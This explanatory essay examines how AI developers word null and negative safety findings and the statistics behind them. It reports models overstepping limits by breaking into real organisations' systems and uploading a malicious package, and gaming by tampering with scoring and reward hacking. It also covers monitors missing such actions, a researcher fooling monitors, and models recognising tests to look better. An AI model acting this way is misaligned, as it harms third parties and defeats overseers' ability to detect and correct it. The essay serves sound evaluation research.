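# How frontier AI developers word negative safety findings, and what the wording supports

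## How a test result becomes a published safety conclusion

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and many publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its safety and capability tests and the company's conclusions. Some developers call it a model card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long, excluding references, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards are usually much longer.

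Many of the conclusions in these documents are negative or hedged. A team looked for something and did not find it, judged that a model fell short of some level of danger, or could not settle the question. Readers outside the company have the published sentence but rarely see the test logs. What they can conclude from the sentence depends on how the company got from the test result to that wording.

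The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It proposed that developers attach a short sheet to each trained model, stating the model's intended use and how well it works for different groups of people. The proposal was meant for models with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 covered a general-purpose model and dangers that a smile detector does not pose, such as help with weapons.

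In September 2023 developers also began to publish *safety frameworks*, policies in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses AI systems for potential catastrophic risks, introduced the idea that year. Sixteen companies promised such a policy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published one by December 2025. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy.

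The frameworks started out voluntary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two legal regimes that now refer to them. A developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what would count as a violation is still unclear. So when a developer writes about its framework's criteria, it is reporting partly on the model and partly on whether it followed its own policy.

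The newest of these documents is the *risk report*, a periodic report in which a developer argues how large the catastrophic risk is across its models, not just from one release. Anthropic (2025) tried out the format in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the chance that its model Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required a report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model to release. Anthropic published the first *Risk Report* (2026) under this rule that February and a second in August. In these reports, the company discusses the models' capabilities and the protections around them, such as filters, monitoring and security against theft, and gives each danger an overall rating.

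### From a threat to a sentence

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model called Heron. Its safety staff worry that someone with no background in computer security could use Heron to break into a town's waterworks control system and cut off the water supply.

A threat model is an account of who could do what harm, and how. It determines what the staff will look for. xAI reasons, for instance, that terrorists who want help synthesising a chemical weapon need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, whereas a rogue model that smuggles out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) has to manipulate people and hack systems, so the two threats need different tests. A danger that nobody has described gets no test, and Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

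Next the company sets a *threshold*, the level of a dangerous capability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. For Heron the staff write: "The model can significantly help a person with basic technical skills to disrupt a public utility." Whether the model crosses this threshold depends mostly on how "significantly" is interpreted, and real thresholds have the same problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Neither company attaches a number to "meaningful" or "significantly".

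Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. One reason was that companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. Some thresholds are more specific. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research reached if, for example, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. But it concedes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

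The staff can't safely test whether Heron would help amateurs cut off a real town's water, so they build simulated waterworks networks and write twenty exercises. Fifteen cover a single step of an attack, such as getting past a login. The other five are whole attacks, each on a different network. The threat was a person working with Heron, but Heron works alone in every exercise because recruiting and observing novices would take months.

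The Grok 4 model card shows how far a proxy test can be from the threat it stands in for. On VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, xAI reports a score of 22.1% for human experts and 60% or 71% for Grok 4, depending on the version. The company cautions that a high score on such tests means more capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", and it rates the overall risk of malicious use as low with its safeguards in place. Whether or not that rating is reasonable, the step to it from a score around three times the experts' is an argument, not a measurement. Going from a poor score to a low-risk rating would also require an argument.

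The staff then give Heron a command line and ten attempts at each exercise. The tools, prompts and number of attempts are part of *elicitation*, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Elicitation is limited by the time available for testing. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reports that METR's evaluation of early versions of those two models took 15 days. Heron solves twelve of the fifteen single steps, but completes none of the whole attacks in fifty attempts.

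The staff still have to interpret those numbers. They exclude the ten attempts on one of the five networks because the simulation crashed every time, which leaves no successes in forty attempts on four networks. They also have to decide what the twelve solved steps mean. A novice might be able to help Heron get from one step to the next, but no exercise measured this.

Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That is a sensible interpretation of the results rather than a direct measurement, and it depends a good deal on the four hard challenges. METR had to decide how to score cheating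 after it caught o3 tampering with a task's scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. It gave successful cheating a score of zero, and a different rule would have changed the measured ability.

The staff then report to the company's safety committee that Heron, working without a human partner, completed no whole attack in forty valid attempts on four simulated networks. It managed most of the individual steps, but they judge that a novice using it would still fail. The committee agrees and makes a *determination*, the formal decision on whether a model meets a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and made the determination. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards,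 and needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. In each case, insiders judge a product their company wants to use or sell. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A determination is yes or no even when the evidence is a matter of degree, but companies have found wording that softens it. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it is "treating" its three new models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. This commits OpenAI to the safeguards for that level without quite asserting that the models have the capability.

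Finally, the company publishes the sentence "Heron does not meet our threshold for attacks on public utilities." This accurately reports the committee's decision but omits the forty attempts, the four networks, the absent human partner and the crashed simulation. A reader will learn of them only if the company includes them elsewhere in the card. Outside testers' findings can lose detail in the same way, since a developer may publish its own summary of their work. OpenAI did this with METR's report on o3, though it also linked to the original. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its risk reports for legal, commercial, safety and privacy reasons, but promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

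The wording can also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. Six days later, the company expanded the alignment section to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Four ways to word the result

The company could instead have described Heron's forty failures by writing that it *did not observe* Heron completing an attack. That statement covers only the tests, so it would remain true even if Heron completed an attack on a fifth network. The Astra card uses similar wording: "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning." CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and steganographic reasoning would be hidden inside ordinary-looking text. How strongly such a statement supports a safety conclusion depends on how likely the search was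 to find a problem if one existed.

The statement that Heron *does not meet the threshold* is a claim about the model. OpenAI made such a claim about the three GPT-5.6 models: "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." Such a claim depends on assumptions as well as the test record. For Heron, the company has to assume that a model with the ability would have succeeded at least once in forty attempts, and that an amateur using Heron would not have supplied what the model lacked.

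A company that thought its exercises too weak to support those assumptions could write that it *cannot rule out* the capability. On August 7, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said of the model that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework". At Critical, the level above High, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI was admitting that its evidence could not settle whether Astra had reached that level. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra does meet the Critical threshold.

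Some published conclusions are *risk ratings in words*. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "Very low but not negligible". By August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also included a rating for alignment risk in the system card for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A risk rating is about harm in the world, so it depends on safeguards and likely users as well as the model's abilities. Heron's makers could call the risk to waterworks very low even if Heron had passed all twenty exercises, so long as they trusted their filters to block requests for that kind of help.

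### What the wording lets an argument use

These differences matter most when someone uses the sentence to support a further argument, such as a safety case. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system poses acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments for frontier AI: the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the capability (control), or the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment).

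Suppose Heron's makers argue that it is safe because it cannot carry out an attack. "We did not observe a completed attack" is a premise for this inability argument, but they also need evidence that the exercises would have revealed the ability if Heron had it. "Heron does not meet the threshold" is the argument's conclusion, so anyone who starts from it accepts every earlier step on trust, from the choice of threat to the discarded attempts. "We cannot rule out the capability" does not support an inability argument. It leads the company towards a control argument, which depends on evidence about filters and monitoring, and for which Heron's failures on the simulated networks matter little. "The risk is very low" is a conclusion drawn from the whole case, so it cannot also be evidence for it.

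Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the relevant threshold for AI research, so it described its pilot report on the model as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy. That single determination made the report's long argument about sabotage a practice exercise for the purposes of the policy.

In its current policy, Anthropic anticipates that its argument for low sabotage risk may at first be simple and rely mostly on what models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects the argument to need some mix of monitoring, code review, restrictions on the models and evidence about their propensities. The evidence for inability was already weakening by August 2026. In a passage that Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, than it had been in earlier reports, because its most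 concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability.

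## "We did not observe": what a search that finds nothing can show

When Heron's makers write that they did not observe a completed attack, they are reporting a *null result*, a test or search that did not find what it looked for. Developers word null results in several ways that differ in literal meaning. "We did not observe X" describes the testers' own records, and it can be true even if nobody was looking for X. "We found no evidence of X" implies that somebody looked and had some idea of what would count as evidence. "We saw no signs of X" is a little stronger, because a sign can be weaker than what most people would call evidence. "We are not aware of X" may only mean that nobody has reported X.

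Writers don't always intend these distinctions, so it is unwise to read much into them. All four wordings omit more important information: what exactly the testers looked for, where and how often they looked, and how likely they were to find it.

Anthropic's September assessment (2026) shows why a reader needs these details. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the computers of real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were supposed to attack simulated networks, but a configuration mistake had left them with internet access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and searched its training records for more examples. It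 found milder cases but "did not observe anything nearing the severity" of the PyPI incident. However, it defined severity by outcomes. This made the search less likely to find a comparable case, because many of the training environments are simulations, in which even terrible reasoning cannot lead to a break-in at a real company.

Anthropic also writes that it "did not find evidence that the model was explicitly aware" of being misleading. Yet its interpretability tools, which are used to infer a model's internal state, gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less confident than its statements implied. Anthropic evidently did not count this as evidence of explicit awareness. That decision is defensible, but readers can't tell from the quoted sentence alone that Anthropic had to make it.

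How much a null result shows depends mostly on sensitivity and coverage. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a test detects a behaviour or capability when it is present. *Coverage* is the share of relevant situations or records that a test or search examined.

### How high a rate a clean record allows

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fixed fraction p of its uses, and testers who never miss anything run n independent trials. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

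p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

Heron did not complete a whole attack in forty valid attempts, so the upper bound on its success rate is 7.2%. At that rate, an attacker who let Heron try ten times would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

Real testers miss some events. If they notice each event with probability s, they see events at a rate of ps rather than p. Seeing none in n trials puts an upper bound of 3/n on ps, and so a bound of about 3/(ns) on p. If a company runs 1,000 trials with an automated grader that detects the misbehaviour half the time, and sees no events, the bound is 3/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the test result is compatible with 60,000 events. The company could truthfully write "we did not observe this behaviour in 1,000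 trials" even if its grader caught only one event in a hundred, but the bound would then be 30%.

A range that wide is plausible. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. One of these monitors combines a Claude Opus 4.8 model, given monitoring instructions, with a further filter. It flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's statements about a simulation as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. These are percentages of actions within one transcript, and a few flags might be enough to alert a person, so they aren't values of s for whole incidents. But Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed this incident.

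The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Heron's are not, because they are ten attempts on each of four networks. If all ten attempts on the same network always end the same way, Heron effectively has four trials, and the upper bound rises from 7% to 53%. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians treat n trials in groups of m as equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, Heron's forty attempts are equivalent to about seven independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 34%.

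Repeating a scenario takes much less work than writing a new one, so a large n will often consist mostly of repeats. In one experiment, Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript after various actions and asked the model about real-world harm. It acknowledges that more samples from the same actions would barely improve precision, because such samples "highly correlate". Anthropic's new test for biased reasoning runs twelve scenarios five times each, and those sixty runs are equivalent to somewhere between twelve and sixty independent trials.

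Poor coverage is worse, because more trials of the same kind can't make up for it. Suppose the 1,000 trials above represent 99% of the model's uses, and the other 1% are unlike anything the company tested. The trials put no limit on the rate in that 1%. In the worst case the model misbehaves every time, which adds 100,000 events in 10 million uses, more than the trials allow for all the other uses together. A million clean trials of the same kind would reduce the 60,000 to 60 but would not change the 100,000.

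### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Rates suit behaviour that occurs occasionally. Whether a model has a hidden goal is more of a yes-or-no question, so it is easier to work with the probability that the goal exists. Ignoring false alarms, a search with sensitivity s finds nothing with probability 1 − s if the goal exists and with probability 1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the goal exists by 1 − s.

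Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a problem exists starts with odds of 1 to 4. After a search with a sensitivity of 0.5 finds nothing, the odds are 1 to 8, or about 11%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, they are 1 to 40, or about 2.4%.

| Probability before the search | After a clean search, s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
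| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Here s is the sensitivity of the whole search, which can be quite different from that of a single trial. Suppose a hidden goal causes misbehaviour in one conversation in a thousand, and a company runs 1,000 trials with a grader that catches half of the misbehaviour. The chance that at least one trial exposes the goal is only 39%, so a clean result lowers a reader's estimate that the goal exists from 20% to 13%. A further clean search reduces the odds by its full factor only if it would not miss the goal for the same reasons as the first.

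The best-known warning about null results comes from a medical paper, Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). Researchers conventionally call a trial's result "not significant" when its P value is above 5%, and Altman and Bland argued that misinterpreting such results was a serious and common problem. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that the treatment doesn't work. The paper's title is good advice about insensitive searches, but it isn't true of every search. Whenever s is above zero, a clean result lowers the probability at least a little, and when s is close to 1 it lowers it a lot. Someone who looks around a kitchen and sees no refrigerator can be confident that there isn't one, but the same look hardly changes the odds that there is a contact lens on the floor.

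Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, contains an argument with this structure, though without the numbers. According to a March review by METR (2026), Anthropic claims that any model it trains under its current practices is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals, which serves as the starting probability. It then claims that its assessment, which drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and external testing, "found no evidence of" such goals in Opus 4.6. Finally, it claims that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from such an assessment, which is a claim about sensitivity, or at least about one cause of low sensitivity.

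This argument is much better than a bare null result because a critic can see which premise to dispute. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in February, it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. The table shows how much such a disagreement can matter. If two readers both start at 20% and accept the same clean result, one who puts the sensitivity at 0.9 will finish at 2.4%, and one who puts it at 0.5 will finish at 11%. The argument can make dangerous goals less probable but can't rule them out, although a section heading in Anthropic's report reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

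Testers can measure a test's sensitivity by running it on something they know to be positive, which laboratory scientists call a positive control. Anthropic used one after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, in which the model gets a hacking task that it cannot complete honestly. It can succeed only by exploiting a package manager, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and using a stolen credential to read private data. None of eight Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), did so in 38% of runs.

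The misbehaving variant shows that a model can attack in this simulation, which makes the eight zeros more informative but not conclusive. The variant's 38% has an error bar of about 26% to 52%, roughly what fifty runs would give. If each of the other models also had fifty runs, a score of zero would still be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 6%. The control also provides little evidence about a model that would attack in reality but recognises the simulation and behaves well in it.

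### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic's search for the incidents themselves is an unusually well-documented case of a search that seemed complete but was not. It began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff collected transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day they had identified three incidents. The company reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

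The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the last, an internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published the post. Victims' complaints may therefore be an unreliable way to detect such incidents.

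Anthropic had used an agentic search, in which an AI system searches the transcripts, because there were many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine with a password it found there, collected more credentials and read one person's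 private information. Anthropic had written in July that the earliest incidents dated to April, which was wrong by three months.

The search missed the January transcript because it wasn't among the 141,006 runs collected. As far as Anthropic's account goes, nobody had read it and judged it harmless. A reader of the July post who applied the 3/n rule could have concluded that any further type of incident occurred in fewer than one run in 47,000. That would have been reasonable for runs like those in the collection, assuming a sensitive search, but it had no bearing on runs outside it. The July post described the collection as "evaluation runs where Claude could have obtained internet access", which gave readers no reason to think that any such runs had been left out.

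Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. It included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

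The naive bound, 3 divided by 481 million, is meaningless here because many of those transcripts probably came from runs with no internet access. The rediscovery of the four known incidents is a kind of positive control, but it doesn't establish high sensitivity, because a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. The four also resemble one another, since they all occurred in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular, and Anthropic knew about all of them before the scan. An incident that left no recognisable address in the transcript would not have reached Claude for review, and Claude might sometimes have accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation, as the monitor did.

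The qualifier "of similar or worse severity" also leaves room for lesser incidents, and the assessment does not address a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Still, the wide scan is decent evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain many similar break-ins, because a scan that found all four known ones would probably not have missed dozens of others.

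Anthropic also changed its mind about transcripts it had already examined. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had called the internet a simulation and apparently believed it. It also said it "saw no evidence in any run described here" of a model pursuing its own goal. For the September assessment, researchers looked beyond what the models had written. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed moments from the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. At one decision point, the stronger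 hints raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely as before to go ahead.

As a result, Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's own statements. In September the company still "found no evidence" of goals beyond the assigned task. The wording has hardly changed since July, but the finding deserves more weight now because the later investigation had more ways to detect such a goal in the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident.

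Coverage also had a gap before any of the models went online. Anthropic's pre-release alignment audits of these models had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the automated auditor running the exercise tries to provoke misbehaviour. Even so, they make the worst case in the earlier arithmetic look less artificial, since behaviour that is rare or mild across the tested situations can be the usual response in an untested one.

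### METR's finding on power-seeking

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports a null result about a more alarming possibility, that AI agents might already be trying to gain power for themselves. The report is a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it uses and monitors them. METR assessed whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents operates on its own without human approval or knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

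The null result concerns the agents' motives. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the assessment, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power".

This sentence is carefully limited. It concerns actions, so an agent that wanted power but had not yet acted on that desire would not contradict it. It covers only egregious actions and excludes artificial scenarios, which researchers construct to see whether a model will misbehave. That exclusion fits METR's general approach, which gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment. Shortening the sentence to "AI agents do not seek power", or even to "METR found no power-seeking goals", would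 be a mistake.

The sensitivity of the search depends on where a power-seeking agent would have shown up. METR collected incidents from public documents such as system cards, from the companies' private reports, and from cheating in its own tests. It also considered the incentives that the companies' training creates, the companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and what it calls "noteworthy absence of evidence". The method could detect misconduct, because METR found plenty of it. But METR could see cheating on hard tasks for itself, in tests where it had the transcripts. An attempt to gain lasting power seems more likely to occur during long work inside a company, where METR depends on the company to notice and report it.

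METR's findings on whether a company would notice are mixed. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so anyone reading the reasoning would probably see a plan. The models were also noticeably weaker at stealth than at engineering. But the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, and a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have flagged the activity almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. On balance, this suggests fairly high sensitivity to elaborate schemes by the models of early 2026, and lower sensitivity to anything that takes little planning.

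The January break-in at Anthropic happened before METR's assessment window, which ran from February 16 to March 16, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, about three months after METR published its report. One participant's records therefore contained a serious real-world incident that nobody could have told METR about. The incident doesn't contradict METR's finding, since Anthropic's preliminary view is that the model was trying to complete its exercise. If anything, it fits METR's broader conclusion about overreach on hard tasks. But it shows that a statement of what METR was "not aware of" is limited by any gaps in the companies' own searches.

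METR says the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of non-public information. This matters more for a null result than for a positive one, because a company with something alarming to hide would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers would not have known. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported METR's key claims were removed in this way.

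METR depends on good relations with the companies and admits that this influenced its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months as capabilities advanced, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

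## What a clean result is worth when the model may recognise the test

An upper bound such as 3/n assumes that a model misbehaves as often in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart and acts differently. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model recognising a test. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. On some questions, Opus 4.6 suspected from the oddly specific wording that it was facing a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answers. This awareness raised its score, but in a test for bad behaviour it could lower the measured rate of that behaviour. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would get the same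 clean result as one that always behaves well.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several of Anthropic's published figures. Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. In separate work, an interpretability tool found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. The 9% and 26% figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tests, but the gap between tests and real conversations is hard to dismiss.

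### Why more trials may not help

Running more trials reduces the risk of missing a rare behaviour by chance. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in 500 has a better than even chance of getting through 300 trials without an incident, but 3,000 more trials would almost certainly expose it. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, however, even three million more trials would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

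Most models are somewhere in between. Suppose a model recognises each test with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. Only about n(1 − r) of n clean trials then show how it behaves when unaware, so the bound becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − r)). With 1,000 trials and r = 0.5, this is 0.6%, not much worse than the usual 0.3%. With r = 0.99, the model is unaware in only about ten trials, and the exact bound is 26%.

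Even this formula probably overstates the value of a clean result, because it assumes that recognition is random. Testers have to contrive a situation to offer a model a strong temptation, and contrived situations are easier to recognise. The model may therefore recognise the very tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. The problem is worse when testers are looking for a hidden goal, since such a goal could give the model a reason to behave well under observation. If the model recognised every test, the sensitivity of the search would be zero, and someone who began with a 20% suspicion should end with the same suspicion.

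### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who work at Oxford, proposed a way to reason about this in May 2026. They take one kind of behaviour and compare its rate in test-like contexts, P_T, with its rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use, P_D. The tasks should be the same or equivalent, while the prompts, tools and formatting around them differ. The Evaluation Differential is

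ED = P_T − P_D

A negative value means the behaviour is more common in use than in tests. The grader has to apply the same standard in both contexts, or a difference in grading will look like a difference in the model's behaviour.

The definition doesn't require the model to be aware of anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points on the institute's scale depending on whether the user phrased a prompt as a question. An evaluation that used only one phrasing would mislead in much the same way as one that the model recognised as a test.

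The paper proves that an average score can't reveal the differential. If half of a benchmark looks like a test and half looks like ordinary use, a model that misbehaves every time in the first half and never in the second scores 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time throughout. The differential is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second. The usual situation is worse, because many safety tests have no realistic half to include in the average.

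How much a differential weakens a published claim depends on the form of the claim. "The model can do X" still holds, because one success in a test establishes it. An upper bound also holds if the test is known to make the behaviour more likely than ordinary use would. The paper calls such claims *ED-stable*. A claim about how often the behaviour occurs in use is *ED-degraded*, meaning that the test result still narrows the plausible range but can't be taken as the rate in use. A claim that the rate in use is below some limit can be *ED-inverted*, meaning that the test appears to support the claim when it is false. If nobody can estimate the differential, the claim is *ED-undetermined*, and readers should treat it as weakened until somebody can.

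The paper's worked example concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not give it. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose that other evidence puts the differential at −20 points. The rate in use is then 5% − (−20%) = 25%, two and a half times the claimed limit. The claim is false whenever the differential is below 5% − 10% = −5 points.

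By the same arithmetic, a smaller differential is enough to make a stronger claim false. If a model never misbehaves in testing and its developer claims a rate below one in a thousand, a differential of just over 0.1 percentage points makes that claim false. No current method can measure a differential that small with any confidence.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also set out an audit procedure. An auditor writes down the exact claim, builds realistic versions of the test tasks, checks whether independent raters can tell them from the originals, and runs the same model on both. The auditor then removes suspicious cues one at a time to find which ones change the model's behaviour, and publishes a restricted claim beside the original.

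The difficult step is building the realistic versions. A model may detect cues that human raters miss, so it might recognise a version as a test even when the raters do not. Some tasks exist only as tests, and for these the claim stays undetermined. Heron's simulated waterworks may be one of them. The paper applies the procedure to published incidents and contains no new measurements.

OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on training models not to scheme is the most informative example. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced such reasoning, so at least part of the measured improvement depended on the models' awareness of being tested. The experiment doesn't establish how often the trained models would scheme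 in real use, because it measured their behaviour only in tests, even when that awareness was suppressed.

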